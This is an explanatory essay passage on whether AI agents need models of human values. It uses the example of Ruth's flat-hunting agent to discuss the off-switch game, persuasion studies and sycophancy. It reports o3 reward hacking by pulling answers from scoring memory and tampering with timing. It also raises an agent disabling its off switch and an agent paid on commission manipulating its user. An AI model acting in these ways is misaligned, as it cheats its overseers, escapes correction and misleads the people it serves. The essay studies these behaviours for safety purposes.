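All three explanations would still fit if we extended the table to every situation Ruth might ever face. Her mother's move to Bath could settle whether Ruth cared about the distance to her mother or to her friends, because the two equations then made different predictions. These explanations always make the same predictions, yet they would justify very different conduct by her agent. The first implies that it should help her stay in Leeds, and the second that it should send her to Bristol.

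Asking Ruth doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because her answers are also behaviour. She might say "I want to stay near Mum", but a perfectly anti-rational Ruth who wanted to leave would say the same thing.

Any values are compatible with her choices, given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever a machine does when it doesn't know her values, there is some set of values by which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. For a single decision between two options, tossing a coin achieves exactly that half, and no other strategy does better in the worst case.

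### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists who face several explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest. The anti-rational Ruth seems absurdly contrived, so one would expect this rule to exclude her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states an explanation, and argue as follows:

1. Any explanation (p, R) that fits Ruth also yields her policy, because one only has to apply p to R. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
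2. Each of the three explanations above takes only a few extra lines once one has the policy. For example, "score 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else" gives the values in the table.
3. So all three are close to the shortest explanations possible.
4. Any explanation can also be reversed by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the values. So the true explanation has an opposite of almost the same length.

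The true explanation is probably much longer than these three. Ruth might value both her career and her mother, and overestimate how lonely she would be in Bristol. A program would have to specify how strong that bias is, along with all her others. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person has to include details like this.

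Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about the true explanation's length as a conjecture. They also note that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. But inventing it would require already knowing the true explanation.

The machine therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that can't be derived from observation alone. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This rules out the anti-rational Ruth, but it misleads the machine when people repeat a mistake. Suppose Ruth pays for her gym every month and hardly ever goes. A machine that assumes she is noisily rational would infer that she probably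 likes paying for a gym she doesn't use. If it instead assumed that people often fail to do what they sincerely plan, it might remind her to go.

People must share many assumptions of this kind, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. The agreement is incomplete, however. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Developers who train a language model on human judgements of good and bad conduct are also making a normative assumption, that those judgements deserve trust. The assumption may be reasonable, but developers could not have derived it even from a full model of everyone's behaviour.

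### Asking before acting

Even if a full model of people isn't enough for alignment by itself, a partial one might be if the machine asks people before it acts. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine would gain by asking. A robot's goal is to benefit a human, but it isn't sure what would. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

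Suppose that Ruth's agent finds a flat in Bristol that will be gone by evening. Signing the lease is worth +10 to her if she wants to move and −20 if she doesn't, and the agent gives a probability of 0.6 that she does. The average values are

sign at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

do nothing: 0

ask Ruth: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking Ruth is best because she knows whether she wants to move, so she can stop the agent if the lease would be a mistake and let it go ahead otherwise. The agent doesn't need to know her reasons.

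If Ruth gives the wrong answer one time in ten, perhaps because she misreads the message, asking is worth

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6

If her error rate is e, the value of asking is 6 − 14e, so asking remains the best option until she is wrong about 43 percent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to leave the decision to the human as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

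Here U is the value of the action to the human, and π(U) is now the probability that she allows an action of that value. The first term is the average result of asking, and the second is the better of acting at once and doing nothing. They prove that Δ is never negative if she allows exactly those actions that benefit her. It is positive if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad.

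However, a more confident machine has less to gain by asking. If the agent is 98 percent sure that Ruth wants to move, signing at once is worth 9.4 on average. Asking her is worth only about 8.8 if she is wrong one time in ten, so the agent signs. If its confidence is justified, this is what Ruth should want, just as a self-driving car shouldn't give a toddler on board an off switch. But an agent that is wrongly confident will ignore her when it should ask. Better prediction therefore doesn't automatically make a machine safer, and it matters at least as much that the machine's confidence matches its accuracy.

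Developers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. An agent with no idea what Ruth wants wouldn't know which of a thousand flats to ask her about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excessive uncertainty does more harm as the number of options grows.

### What the agent must still know about Ruth

The agent needs some knowledge of a person even to ask her questions well. It must know to ask before signing a lease but not before renewing a library book. It has to describe the flat in terms she understands, and estimate how much she could gain or lose and how often she errs. This is much less than a full model of her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the original paper's assumptions about human error as unrealistic, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever pattern the human's errors follow.

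The agent needs a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It has to assume that Ruth's answers tend to favour what is good for her. If she were perfectly anti-rational, she would allow the lease only when she didn't want to move, and asking her would be worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. The assumption is very plausible, but the agent can't derive it from her answers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the robot learns about the human's wishes only from her decision. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. This could happen with Ruth's agent, which can read her messages. The game also assumes that the robot already aims at the human's benefit, so it doesn't address how to get a machine to aim at Ruth's.

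### Knowing what people want and doing it

Machines can often identify what people want well enough. The 2022 Quanta column argued that machines would have to grasp humanlike concepts before they could be aligned, and called this AI's most important open problem. Its example was that we want an assistant to be truthful, but also to protect people's privacy and avoid insulting them. Today's language models handle such cases much better than those of 2022. They can usually give sensible reasons why Ruth might not mention the Bristol offer to her mother until she has decided.

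But a model can know what someone wants without acting on it. In one example from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. In one attempt, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory and returned it, then interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether cheating of this kind followed the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

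An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the model considered the user's intentions while it was working. Still, the model evidently had this information and cheated anyway, probably because training had rewarded it for passing tests, honestly or not. A better understanding of its users would not by itself have changed what training rewarded.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The Quanta column objects that human intelligence is closely tied to our goals, values and social lives, and that a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals in a similar way. That may be true of machines that develop among people, but language models will pursue many different goals if prompted to. Denning says machine intelligence "does not appear to care about us", which seems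 a better reason for concern than its failure to understand us.

### Changing the minds of strangers

A machine doesn't need to understand people fully to influence them. The best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either a human or one of several language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

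| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves, were paid to prepare for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

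The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied, not from insight into the person. The typical conversation had only six exchanges, which left little time to get to know a stranger. An AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, those that made more such claims were more persuasive. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people largely couldn't tell them apart.

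Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a message becomes when it is tailored to the individual. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study that found messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a large study by Hackenburg's group that found only small effects. In either case, a model that simulates Ruth poorly might still change her mind.

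The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Participants who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave 6.6 pence more.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted by text with strangers, so a canvasser may do better on the doorstep, and a friend may do much better than either.

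Persuasion matters for alignment because asking Ruth is useful only if her answer is her own. Suppose that her agent earns a commission on leases and can talk her into any flat. She now approves whether or not she wants to move, so asking her is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

which is exactly what signing without asking was worth. If it succeeds with only half of the refusals, asking is worth 2 instead of 6. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they choose badly by the standard of their own values. This seems a sensible definition, but applying it requires knowing what those values are, and so depends on normative assumptions again.

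### The case for machines that know little about people

If knowing about people makes it easier to fool them, perhaps some machines should know very little about people. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They distinguish what people would want on reflection from what they approve of with limited time and information. A machine that has learned to predict approval may produce things that only look good.

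Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI system that designs a city's transport network, which experts examine and find convincing. The value of the experts' approval depends on what the system knows. Suppose that half of its designs are good, and that experts approve 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Of 100 designs, they approve 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 90 percent of the approved designs are good. Now suppose that the system has also learned what impresses experts, and that they approve 80 percent of its bad designs. They then approve 45 good ones and 40 bad ones, so only about 53 percent of the approved designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a pupil who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

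Some evidence suggests that language models learn to please in this way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with their views over a correct one. Training a model on such preferences can teach it to flatter.

Knowledge of people could also make a programming error more harmful. If someone accidentally reverses the sign of a machine's goal, a puzzle-solving machine fails at puzzles, but a machine with a detailed account of what people value pursues whatever they value least. A machine whose goal includes human welfare may also give others a reason to threaten that welfare to get what they want from the machine. A sufficiently detailed simulation of Ruth's grief might itself suffer, if programs can have experiences.

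Kumar and Garrabrant admit that machines without knowledge of people would be hard to use. Even designing a transport network requires knowing something about where people go and how long they will wait. People who supervise and correct a machine's reasoning also teach it about themselves, so withholding that knowledge could mean giving up a useful safeguard. Language models learn from human writing, so it is too late to withhold it from them.

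The proposal is more practical when a test doesn't depend on anyone's approval. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, however convincing the proof seems to a reader. Engineers could also test a transport network by simulating journeys, but they would still have to decide whether a shorter average journey justified longer waits in the suburbs.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all. This seems too strict for Ruth's agent. It has to know enough about her to judge when to interrupt her dinner, but it doesn't need to understand her childhood to ask before signing a lease. It would be safer still if the agent earned no commission and a separate program, with no stake in her answer, checked the facts it gave her.
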